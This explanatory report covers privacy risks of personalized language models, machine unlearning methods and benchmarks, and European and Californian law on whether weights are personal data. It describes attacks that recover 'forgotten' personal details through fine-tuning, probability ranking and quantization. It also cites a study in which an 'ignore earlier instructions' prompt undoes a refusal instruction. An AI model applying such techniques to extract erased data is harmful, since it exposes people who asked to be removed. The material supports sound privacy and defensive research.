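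Protecting the finished adapter file isn't always enough, because a thief may be able to copy the adapter without it. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this using the intermediate values that some secure training methods reveal. Values from a single training step on 32 examples were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. That adapter sorted texts into categories for a business, so the result doesn't show that someone could copy private facts this way.

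#### The wrong user's adapter

A service with millions of adapters has to load the right one for every message, and current software can serve thousands of them at once from a single base model. A mistake could attach Mara's adapter to a stranger's session. Companies have made similar mistakes with text. Mireshghallah and Li cite a flaw in Meta AI, reported in July 2025, that let users see other people's prompts and the replies. A stranger who sees someone else's chat knows at once that something is wrong, but a stranger who gets answers shaped by someone else's adapter may notice only an odd tone, or a mention of a brother they don't have, and assume the model is making things up. A test with four users can't measure how often the wrong adapter would be loaded.

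#### Shared parts that learn from users

The guarantee holds only while the shared experts learn nothing from users, and a company will want them to improve. Schneider and colleagues suggest updating the experts from users' interactions with DP-SGD, the differentially private training method. A limited trace of Mara's data could then remain in the experts after her folder is erased. The company could promise her only that her data's influence is below some limit ε, not that it is zero, and each further round of updates would use up more of that limit. The paper leaves open whether the method would give useful results with a strict enough ε.

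### Eight numbers in place of an adapter

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues propose a way to shrink the personal part almost to nothing. They first examined how much of a personal adapter is specific to one user. To do this, they looked for directions of change shared by adapters trained separately for different people. Thirty-two directions found from one group of users accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

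Their system, LINEUP, therefore stores most of what it learns about personalization in shared weights. It trains a bank of 32 small LoRA-like factors on the histories of one group of people, the source users. When a new user asks a question, the software uses that person's history to pick out relevant factors, and the question determines how to combine the four that the model will use. The only thing it then trains for the new user is a code of eight numbers, c, which adjusts the model's intermediate results, h:

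h′ = h + V × c

V is a shared matrix that LINEUP learned from the source users. The full formula also limits the adjustment to certain positions in the text. The code takes up 16 bytes. Sui and colleagues compared LINEUP with personal adapters made with the One PEFT Per User method, which had 4.19 million parameters each.

LINEUP had the best average results on all six tasks, which included tagging movies, predicting product ratings and writing titles in a person's style. It tagged movies correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the personal adapters. Without the eight-number code it still scored 63.4%, so most of the benefit came from the shared factors and the user's history.

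The code's small size is an advantage for Tom. Sixteen bytes (128 bits) could in principle hold about five random seven-digit phone numbers, but the code can act only through adjustments learned from other people, so it is hard to see how training could write his number into it. For the same reason, the code can't be used to remember what Mara said. The tasks involve taste and style, and an assistant that has to recall a phone number would still need external memory.

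Deleting only the code would also accomplish little. The software needs Mara's history to choose the factors, so the company keeps either her past texts or something calculated from them, and would have to erase that too. The source users' data is harder to delete, because it has shaped weights that everyone shares and there is no separate file to remove. In the experiments the source users and the new users were different people, but a real service would most likely draw its source users from its customers. Sui and colleagues point out that the histories, codes and shared parts all still need privacy safeguards. Their main experiments measure accuracy and storage, not deletion or leakage.

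### Is memorization the main risk?

Nearly every failure in this evidence involves stored text or careless software rather than a model reciting its training data. This fits Mireshghallah and Li's argument that privacy researchers pay too much attention to memorization. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data. Another 43.6% addressed direct leaks of chats, mostly with techniques that keep data away from a central server, which is not how the big assistants work. Only 2.0% covered leaks through an assistant's inputs and outputs, the category that includes Gemini's emails.

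The leaks they list from 2025 were mostly ordinary security failures. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million lines of logs, including chats, open to the public. A breach at OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several chatbots, exposed over 34 million messages.

However, a count of papers can't show that researchers have their priorities wrong. Some problems need more research than others, and a company can put a password on a database without new research. The training-data category also includes defenses as well as attacks, such as work on differential privacy and on removing data from models. Leaks of text are easier to confirm than leaks from weights, so a list of known incidents overrepresents leaks of text.

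Mireshghallah and Li's case against worrying about memorization applies only to the first long training run. They call the risks from fine-tuning real and understudied, and a personal adapter trained to remember facts is an extreme case of fine-tuning.

The evidence mostly supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that, with today's assistants, Tom has more to fear from a saved note, an old chat or an email than from the weights. With a personal adapter, the two kinds of risk combine. A stranger can get at the adapter only through theft or a loading error, the sort of everyday failure that Mireshghallah and Li want people to take more seriously. How much the stranger then learns about Tom depends on how much the adapter has memorized.

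## Removing one person from a shared model

Deleting Mara's adapter removes everything it learned from her, but shared weights have no separate part for her that could be deleted. Suppose a company has trained a shared model on her letter, and Tom finds out and asks the company to remove his details. Deleting the transcript would not change the trained weights.

### Why the company can't subtract one chat

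A LoRA adapter stores its whole change to the weights as the product BA, so an operator can undo it by subtracting BA. Ordinary training mixes everyone's changes together. Even if the company had recorded the update that included Mara's letter, subtracting it would give the wrong result, because every later update was computed from weights that her letter had already altered.

A model with a single weight shows why subtracting a person's update can fail to remove its effect. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway toward a target. Mara's example has a target of 4, so it moves the weight to 2. The next user's example has a target of 0 and moves the weight back to 1. If the company subtracts Mara's change of 2, the weight ends up at −1, because the second user's update had already undone half of hers. Without her example, the weight would have stayed at 0. A real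 model has billions of weights and may go through thousands of updates after Mara's.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Their definition of exact unlearning therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data with Mara's chat, m, and D′ the same data without it. A is the training program and U is the removal procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

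Pr[U(A(D), m) is in S] = Pr[A(D′) is in S]

Exact unlearning must leave a model no different from one trained without the person's data. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison but allows a small difference, so Bourtoule and colleagues reject it as a substitute.

Retraining from scratch without the chat meets the definition. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. A company that uses chats only for fine-tuning could go back to the model it saved before fine-tuning and repeat the training from there without the chat. That takes much less work, but still too much to repeat for every request.

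### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. The company divides the training data into parts called shards and puts each message in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. These models never exchange updates.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
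4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove a message, it goes back to the copy saved before that message's slice and retrains that one model without the message.

With 20 shards, one removal request affects a twentieth of the data. Dividing each shard into slices reduces the work further, by an amount that depends on which slice holds the message. With 50 slices per shard, removing a message from the last slice takes about 1/510 of the work of full retraining. Averaged over all positions, slices cut the work of retraining a shard by only about a third.

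The time savings disappear as requests accumulate. If 100 requests fall at random across 20 shards, the chance that a given shard receives none is (19/20)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A company that saved up the requests and handled them together would therefore almost certainly have to retrain every model. Handling them one at a time would take about as much work as five full training runs, not counting any reduction from slices. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

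The company also has to keep each user's data together. If it scattered Mara's twenty letters at random, they would land in about 13 of the 20 shards, and removing her would mean retraining about 13 models. Putting all her chats in one shard solves this for Mara but not for Tom, since the company couldn't have known to group her chats with those of other users who mention him.

SISA worked well on simple tasks. With 20 shards, it handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn a hard task.

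Language modeling is also a hard task. The company would have to train 20 complete models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them for every token it generates. With 50 slices per shard, it would also have to save 1,000 copies of the weights, or about 350 terabytes for a model the size of GPT-3. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for language models because of these computing and storage requirements. It also describes a lighter version that keeps one base model and trains a separate adapter on each shard, but that version was built for recommendation systems and scales poorly to large datasets.

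### Approximate unlearning

Most researchers therefore try to alter the finished model. They collect a forget set, the texts to remove, and usually a retain set, a sample of texts the model should still handle well. The oldest method, gradient ascent, runs the training step backwards on the forget set:

new weight = old weight + η × (gradient for that weight)

Each training step raises the loss on Mara's letter and makes Tom's number less likely. But the loss has no upper limit, so the steps keep raising it after the number has become unlikely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model soon writes gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

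Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget set as a collection of rejected replies, as in direct preference optimization but without any preferred ones. It minimizes:

L = (2 ÷ β) × average of ln(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to a text in the forget set, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting, often 0.1. At first p equals p₀, and NPO's updates are as strong as those of gradient ascent. As p falls, the updates weaken, so the model collapses much more slowly than it does under gradient ascent.

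NPO still doesn't stop at the right point. Suppose the original model gave Tom's seven digits a probability of 90%. A model that had never seen them would give them a probability of about one in ten million, so unlearning should stop there. But with β at 0.1, NPO's weight on the gradient at that point is still about a third of its starting value.

Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's intermediate results instead of its answers. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the part of its loss that covers the forget set:

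L = average over tokens of ‖h − c × u‖²

In this formula, h is the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for a token, u is a random direction and c sets its strength. Training pushes h toward the same meaningless values for every text in the forget set, while a second term keeps h close to its original values on other texts.

Some newer methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) inserts small adapters after some of the feed-forward layers and trains only those. This takes little compute and is easy to reverse, but if the model file leaks, a thief could remove the adapters and recover the original model.

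### TOFU, MUSE and tests on personal data

In *TOFU*, the first widely used benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all of them, tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the four methods they tried worked well. NPO was later the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the authors or more.

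*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight removal methods on models trained on Harry Potter books or BBC news. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. However, the methods made the models less useful, and they worked poorly for large removals and for requests that arrived one after another. All but one also severely leaked which texts had been in the training data. Some raised the loss on the removed texts far above the loss on texts the model had never seen, and an attacker can recognize a text by an unusually high loss as well as by a low one.

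Scores on these benchmarks have improved a great deal. On TOFU's easiest task, forgetting two authors, an AI judge gave *BLADE* (August 2026) a leakage score of 0.010, compared with 1.230 for NPO. *BLADE* also did about as well as NPO on the authors it was supposed to keep, but it still did worse after the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on the forgotten material.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on news articles and on real personal details, such as email addresses, from the Enron archive. They then tried 19 ways of making it forget a fifth of the details. The table shows how many of the details meant to be forgotten five of the models revealed when asked directly, before and after fine-tuning on 50 examples. It also includes a model trained on the news alone. The last column scores each model's answers to questions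 about the news.

| Model | Asked directly | After brief fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Trained without the details | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look nearly perfect at first, but more than half the details come back after fine-tuning. The 13.1% in the last row probably reflects guessing, since many company email addresses are based on a person's name. RMU comes closest to that figure but loses more than two-thirds of the news score. The comparison isn't quite even, because fine-tuning ran for ten passes for gradient ascent and RMU and three for the others.

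The team also checked the four-fifths of the details that they hadn't tried to remove. After gradient ascent, the model revealed only 0.4% of these when asked directly, and 54.7% after fine-tuning, almost the same as for the details they had targeted. This suggests that the method mainly taught the model not to answer that kind of question. If a company used gradient ascent to remove Tom's number, the model might also stop giving out his clinic's number.

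### Getting the information back

Fine-tuning is the strongest general attack on unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the removed facts and measured recovery of others that couldn't be guessed from them. Fine-tuning on the known facts restored 88% of the original accuracy on the others. The training text doesn't have to come from the forget set. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) recovered forgotten content by fine-tuning on harmless public text. The *Sleeping Secrets* attack, which trained only on the model's own guesses, had little effect after unlearning.

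An attacker who has the weights may be able to recover deleted information without training the model. A language model builds its answer layer by layer, and software can translate the results of a middle layer into likely words. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used this method on GPT-J after editing its weights to delete single facts. With 20 guesses, they found the deleted answer in the middle layers 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the weights, worked 29% of the time. The facts were general knowledge, which a model may have seen many times, so a phone number from one chat could be easier to delete.

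In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested details more like Tom's. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained models to recite them all. Then they removed some and looked at the token probabilities. Gradient ascent often makes the right answer less likely than any wrong one, so the team picked the least likely letter or digit at each position. Against one version of gradient ascent, this recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the postcodes. The test covered only five people's postcodes, so the exact figure means little. But the same method revealed nothing about the postcodes on a model that had never seen them.

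Personal data was just as easy to extract from a model trained to answer "I don't know". When the team restricted its output to digits that could form a birth year, it gave nearly all the right years. NPO protected the data better, though a wider search still found postcodes that were closer to the real ones than random guesses were.

#### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, the software rounds each weight, w, to the nearest multiple of a step size, Δ:

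compressed weight = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ)

Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.231 to 0.228, both values round to 0.2, so compression erases the change. Unlearning methods usually keep their changes this small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on the books and news from MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit compression.

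This can happen without anyone attacking the model. A company could remove Tom's number, test the full model, and then release a compressed version that still produces it. Personal details may be less exposed, since compression alone recovered little in the experiment with invented people. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also found a case in which neither compression nor clever prompts restored anything, but fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to 78.2, compared with 78.9 before unlearning.

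### Methods that resist recovery

Most of these attacks on approximate unlearning need the model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it, and a stranger typing into a chatbot has neither. If the model is closed, making Tom's number very hard to elicit may therefore prevent most of the harm, even if a trace remains. People who have the weights or can fine-tune the model may still be able to recover the number.

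They can also object that any model can learn a fact by training on it, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the fact was still there. This is a fair objection, and better tests now allow for it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, gives the same extra training to an unlearned model and to one that never saw the data:

robustness = (drop in the other model's forgetting score) ÷ (drop in the unlearned model's forgetting score), up to a maximum of 1

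If the unlearned model's score falls by 40 points and the other model's by 10, robustness is 0.25. The unlearned model relearned four times as much, which suggests that it still held some of the removed information.

Compression looks like the easiest of these problems to fix. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues put the unlearning into a LoRA adapter, which concentrates the change so that it survives rounding. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues update only the layers that matter most for the forgotten material. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) found that 4-bit compression generally still weakens unlearning.

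Progress against the other attacks is more uneven. Patil and colleagues cut the recovery rate in the middle layers from 38% to 2.4% by deleting the answer there too, but their defense against rephrasing didn't work unless they damaged the model. *PrivUn* constrained several layers at once, which lowered the recovery rate under fine-tuning attacks to 30.4% and harmed the model much less than RMU did. *RepSelect* (June 2026) almost completely resisted both compression and fine-tuning on harmless text, but it was tested on knowledge about hazardous biology rather than people.

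#### Training a fresh copy

The most promising approach is to replace the old weights rather than repair them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. The outputs matched almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something that no longer showed in its outputs.

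A model with random weights was then trained to imitate the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Imitating a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning also worked well, though less consistently. This training, called distillation, passed on the first model's behavior but not the knowledge hidden in its weights.

A full copy costs about as much as training a new model, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

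damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the old model is kept, and β controls the size of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. At its strongest, this method used 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain on perfectly filtered data, and the resulting model was just as resistant to relearning.

No company would pay to distill a model for Tom alone. But it could handle many removal requests at once, and many companies already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so the extra cost might be small. However, the language experiments removed half of what a 100-million-parameter model had learned, and we don't yet know whether distillation would also remove one phone number from a much larger model.

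### Finding everything about Tom

All these methods need a forget set, and the company may not be able to assemble one. Chen and colleagues call finding every private item in a large training set "practically impossible". A search for Tom's name would miss some mentions of him, and searching other people's chats would intrude on their privacy.

A model can learn things about a person that aren't stated in any chat. Wei and colleagues planted chats in which people talked in keeping with an invented personality, then asked the model which of ten usernames matched a description of that personality. For chats repeated 64 times, their best attack picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they gave the model a username and asked for the matching personality, the results were no better than guessing. A company that deleted only explicit statements about Tom would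 miss clues like these.

Gradient ascent and NPO train on the text they are supposed to remove. If Mara deletes her chat and the company erases every copy, it no longer has her letter to train on. To use these methods, the company would have to alter the model before erasing the text, or keep the text for longer than Mara wants.

### Checking that the information is gone

Tom can test the model by asking for his number. Patil and colleagues argue that he shouldn't be satisfied if it turns up anywhere among, say, 20 answers. But if it never appears, that proves little. The experiment with English and Korean shows that two models can give nearly the same answers while one retains far more.

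Hu and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor must be able to inspect the model's internals. An auditor with the weights could rank Tom's number among all ten million possibilities, as in the exposure test. Ranking first would suggest that the model still holds the number, and ranking last would suggest that unlearning went too far. A single number can rank anywhere by chance, so the auditor would need to check many removed numbers together. The choice of test also matters, since a common membership test used in *PrivUn* scored worse than guessing both before and after unlearning.

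Even full access to the weights wouldn't prove what the company trained on because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, different training data can produce the same weights. Maini and colleagues cite a result by Thudi and others that auditing is sometimes impossible even with a record of the whole training run. With exact unlearning, the evidence is the procedure, so an auditor would check the company's data and software to confirm that it retrained without Mara's chat. Today, Tom would have to rely on the company's claim that it did this.

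### Filtering the output instead

A company could leave the weights unchanged and block Tom's number whenever the model produces it. A filter works at once, costs little and can cover every version of the model the company runs. It would probably protect Tom from most strangers who use the chatbot.

The filter has to compare replies with the number Tom wanted the company to forget, so the company has to keep a record of it. Storing a scrambled version doesn't help much, because a computer can quickly scramble all ten million seven-digit numbers and look for a match. Someone might also get around the filter by asking for the digits as words or in reverse. Tom's illness is even harder to filter. Blocking every reply that mentions both "Tom" and "lithium" would affect thousands of other people called Tom, and would miss a reply that calls him "Mara's brother".

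Some methods that researchers call unlearning are filters of this kind. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) used a second model to adjust the original model's token probabilities, and scored 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting on TOFU's easiest task. Hu and colleagues note that such methods leave the original weights intact, so anyone who has those weights can run the model without the adjustment.

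Telling the model not to discuss something is weaker still. In *DUET* (January 2026), an added instruction cut a model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. When the researchers trained the model to behave as if it had the instruction, the same prompt raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. A user's prompt also can't switch off a filter outside the model.

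### Models built from the first one

By the time Tom complains, the company may have built other models from the one it trained on Mara's letter. Any model made by further training, including versions customers have fine-tuned, started with whatever the original weights contained about him. If the company published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

A model that trained only on the first model's output is less likely to have Tom's number, but it could have learned the number if that output included it, for example in a practice letter. Removing Tom from the first model wouldn't change the second, so the company would have to track which models supplied training data to which others. The distillation experiments suggest that it is better to remove the information before training a new model, because the new model then learns from output that no longer contains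 it.

For most requests, waiting for the next version of the model may be the practical option. If the company trains that version from scratch without Mara's letter and retires the old one, it achieves exact unlearning, but with a delay. This fails if the new model starts from the old weights or learns from text the old model wrote about Tom.

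## Whether the law treats weights as personal data

If a user asks a company in Europe to erase their details, the request covers the transcript and the training copies, because these are plainly personal data. Whether the company also has to change the model depends on whether the weights count as personal data. If they do, the user can ask what information the model contains about them and have it corrected or erased. If they don't, the user's rights cover only the stored text and the model's replies, and the company can leave the weights alone no matter how much of the user's information they contain.

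The answer also matters to companies that use models someone else trained. Francis, Do and Gray write in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a company buying or licensing a model that contains personal information would have the same duties as if it bought a large database of it.

### What the GDPR lets Tom ask for

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, which nobody can link to a person by such means.

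Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on several grounds, and at least two could help Tom. One is that the company used the data unlawfully. It probably did so with the sentence about lithium, because none of the exceptions for health data seems to apply. Another is that Tom objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has a month to act on his request, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

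Under Article 17, a company can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression and information, to meet a legal duty or perform a public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving, scientific research or statistics. Freedom of information may protect a chatbot's answers about a politician's record, but it is a poor reason to keep details of a private person's medication. Article 17 has no exception for data that is technically hard to remove.

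The rights of access and correction are hard to apply to weights, since nobody can list what the weights hold about a particular person. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had given false information about a person. OpenAI had neither corrected the information nor answered a request to say what data it had used, according to *Generative AI and Data Protection*.

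False answers complicate the question because a model may invent a fact about someone who appears nowhere in its training data. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a German law professor's reply to a consultation by the federal regulator, argues that such answers still conflict with the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. If a chatbot wrongly says that Tom has been in the hospital, he can object to the answer regardless of what the weights contain.

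### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published the best-known argument against treating weights as personal data, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. In its example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each token is to follow the others. In the authority's view, the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" concerns the German language, not a woman called Mia Müller.

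The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that each serves to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas a token or a weight does not.

The Hamburg authority acknowledged that attackers can sometimes make fine-tuned models reproduce their training data. But under the court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The authority thought extraction might fail both tests. An attacker needs expertise, and needs the original training data to check whether an answer is real or a lucky guess.

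On this view, storing a language model isn't processing personal data. A company can also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, because only the developer is responsible for the violation. Tom could demand that his data be erased from the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

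The argument about tokens would also exclude a text file of Mara's letter, which contains only numbers that stand for characters. Yet nobody doubts that the file is personal data, because software can turn the numbers back into the letter. Hamburg answered a similar objection about encryption by saying that a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing can restore a model's whole training set. Hamburg is right about the whole training set, but Tom's complaint concerns one phone number. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model has memorized personal data, the model itself could count as personal data.

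Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, at least for shared models. The attacks on fine-tuned models described earlier often needed a person's name, access to token probabilities and dozens of guesses. But it doesn't apply to Mara's adapter. Its developers trained it to answer questions about what she said, so anyone who can load it can find out just by asking.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner no longer defends the paper. Pesch's *AI hot mess* reports that the commissioner abandoned its position at a court hearing in May 2025, citing two people who were there. One of them was on the side suing Meta, but the commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that a European opinion has replaced the paper.

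### The European test

That opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Ireland's regulator had asked the board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) answered that such a model is not always anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each one separately. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original but still contains the information.

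Under the board's opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract the data of any person in its training data directly from the model, or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident. Regulators also have to consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as a thief with a copy of the weights.

The company has to support its claim with evidence, such as records of how it kept personal data out of the training set and how well the model resists known attacks. Differential privacy could help, but the opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about how small ε has to be.

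#### A shared model

This test is very hard for a large general-purpose chatbot to pass, because one person's data is enough to fail it. Pesch notes that a prompt as simple as "Who is …?" can extract training data from a chatbot. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT also recovered some people's contact details.

However, a model can contain somebody's personal data without containing Tom's. Article 17 covers only data about him, so the company would still have to find out whether the weights retain his number, for example with the exposure test. If it finds no trace, there is probably nothing to erase.

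Some lawyers think the same weights can be personal data or not, depending on who uses the model. In *Language models with and without personal data*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER describes the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and asks how likely someone is to enter such a prompt in a particular application. A company that uses the model only to sort invoices is unlikely to ask about Tom. A public chatbot is different, because its operator can't predict what Tom's neighbors or employer will type.

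Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, consulted on these questions in 2025 and got very different answers. Bitkom, the country's main technology industry association, says in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that whether a model is anonymous depends on its design and on how people could realistically identify someone from it. D64 (2025), a digital policy group, considers it almost impossible for a language model to be anonymous when developers train it on personal data in bulk, as they usually do. The regulator seems closer to D64. In January 2026, two of its staff told an audience that AI models usually can't be fully and reliably anonymized (Bortnikov and Gosten, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, 2026).

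Whether weights count as personal data may depend on how much evidence a regulator demands. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority reviewed a plan by the city's police to train video surveillance software on local footage. The research institute that develops the software said the footage was a very small part of the training data, so recovering it was practically impossible. The authority raised no serious objection, and its report describes no attempt to extract anything. That reasoning would be risky for a chatbot. Users' chats are also a small part of a language model's data, but companies usually train on them last, when models retain the most. Pesch wants regulators to require companies to study the risks and present their results.

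#### Mara's adapter

The adapter is a much easier case, because the EDPB says that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about the people it was trained on. Its examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that person, and any model designed to give out personal data from its training when asked about a particular person. Dennis and colleagues' adapters fit the second example, so the company can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that extraction is unlikely.

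The adapter is Mara's personal data in any case, because the company stores it under her account and it describes her. It is also Tom's personal data if it retains what she said about him. Even the eight-number code that LINEUP stores for each user is probably that user's personal data.

If Mara trains the adapter on her own computer and keeps it there, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities probably covers her. If it does, Tom could ask his sister to delete the adapter, but the GDPR would not require her to do so.

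### California's AB 1008

California's law focuses on what an AI system can produce. AB 1008, signed in September 2024, amends the state's privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an earlier draft of the bill as listing "the model weights of artificial neural networks". By July 3, 2024, the bill referred to AI systems instead, according to a memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024). The change matters because a system can include both the model and the filters and software around it, and the law doesn't define "system". The technology industry group CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, partly for that reason.

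Francis and colleagues found a legislative analysis from August 2024 that lists ways to comply with a deletion request. A company could filter the system's inputs and outputs, leave the person's information out of the training data, fine-tune the model, or change its parameters directly. If regulators follow that analysis, a company could comply by using a filter, without changing the weights.

The law doesn't specify how likely the output has to be. Read literally, it covers a model that would produce Tom's number once in a billion replies, and even a program that prints random digits. Regulators will need either a test of likelihood, as in Europe, or a requirement that the output come from what the system learned.

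Mara can use California's right to delete to have her adapter deleted. AB 1008 does little for Tom, because it doesn't extend that right to people a user mentions. The table compares the three approaches.

| Approach | Shared model trained on Mara's letter | Mara's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg paper (2024, since replaced) | Not personal data; Tom's rights cover inputs and outputs | Not personal data on a literal reading, but the reasoning doesn't fit |
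| Opinion 28/2024 | Personal data unless the company shows that extraction is very unlikely for everyone | Personal data |
| AB 1008 | Can hold personal information if the system can output it; a filter may be enough | Can hold personal information; Mara can have it deleted, but Tom can't |

### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, two courts decided under copyright law whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. The technical question was similar to the one about Tom's number.

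GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court found that the models contained the lyrics, and that memorizing them counted as making a copy. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court noted that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100%. The court also rejected OpenAI's defense that an exception for text and data mining covered the copies, because a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

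The court held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. It ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed, because an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

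The British and German courts disagreed about the law, but they also had different facts, so the contrast between their rulings may be less sharp than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes. Getty didn't claim that the model stored its photographs, whereas GEMA could show a language model reproducing lyrics almost word for word. A British court with GEMA's evidence might find that a language model contains a copy.

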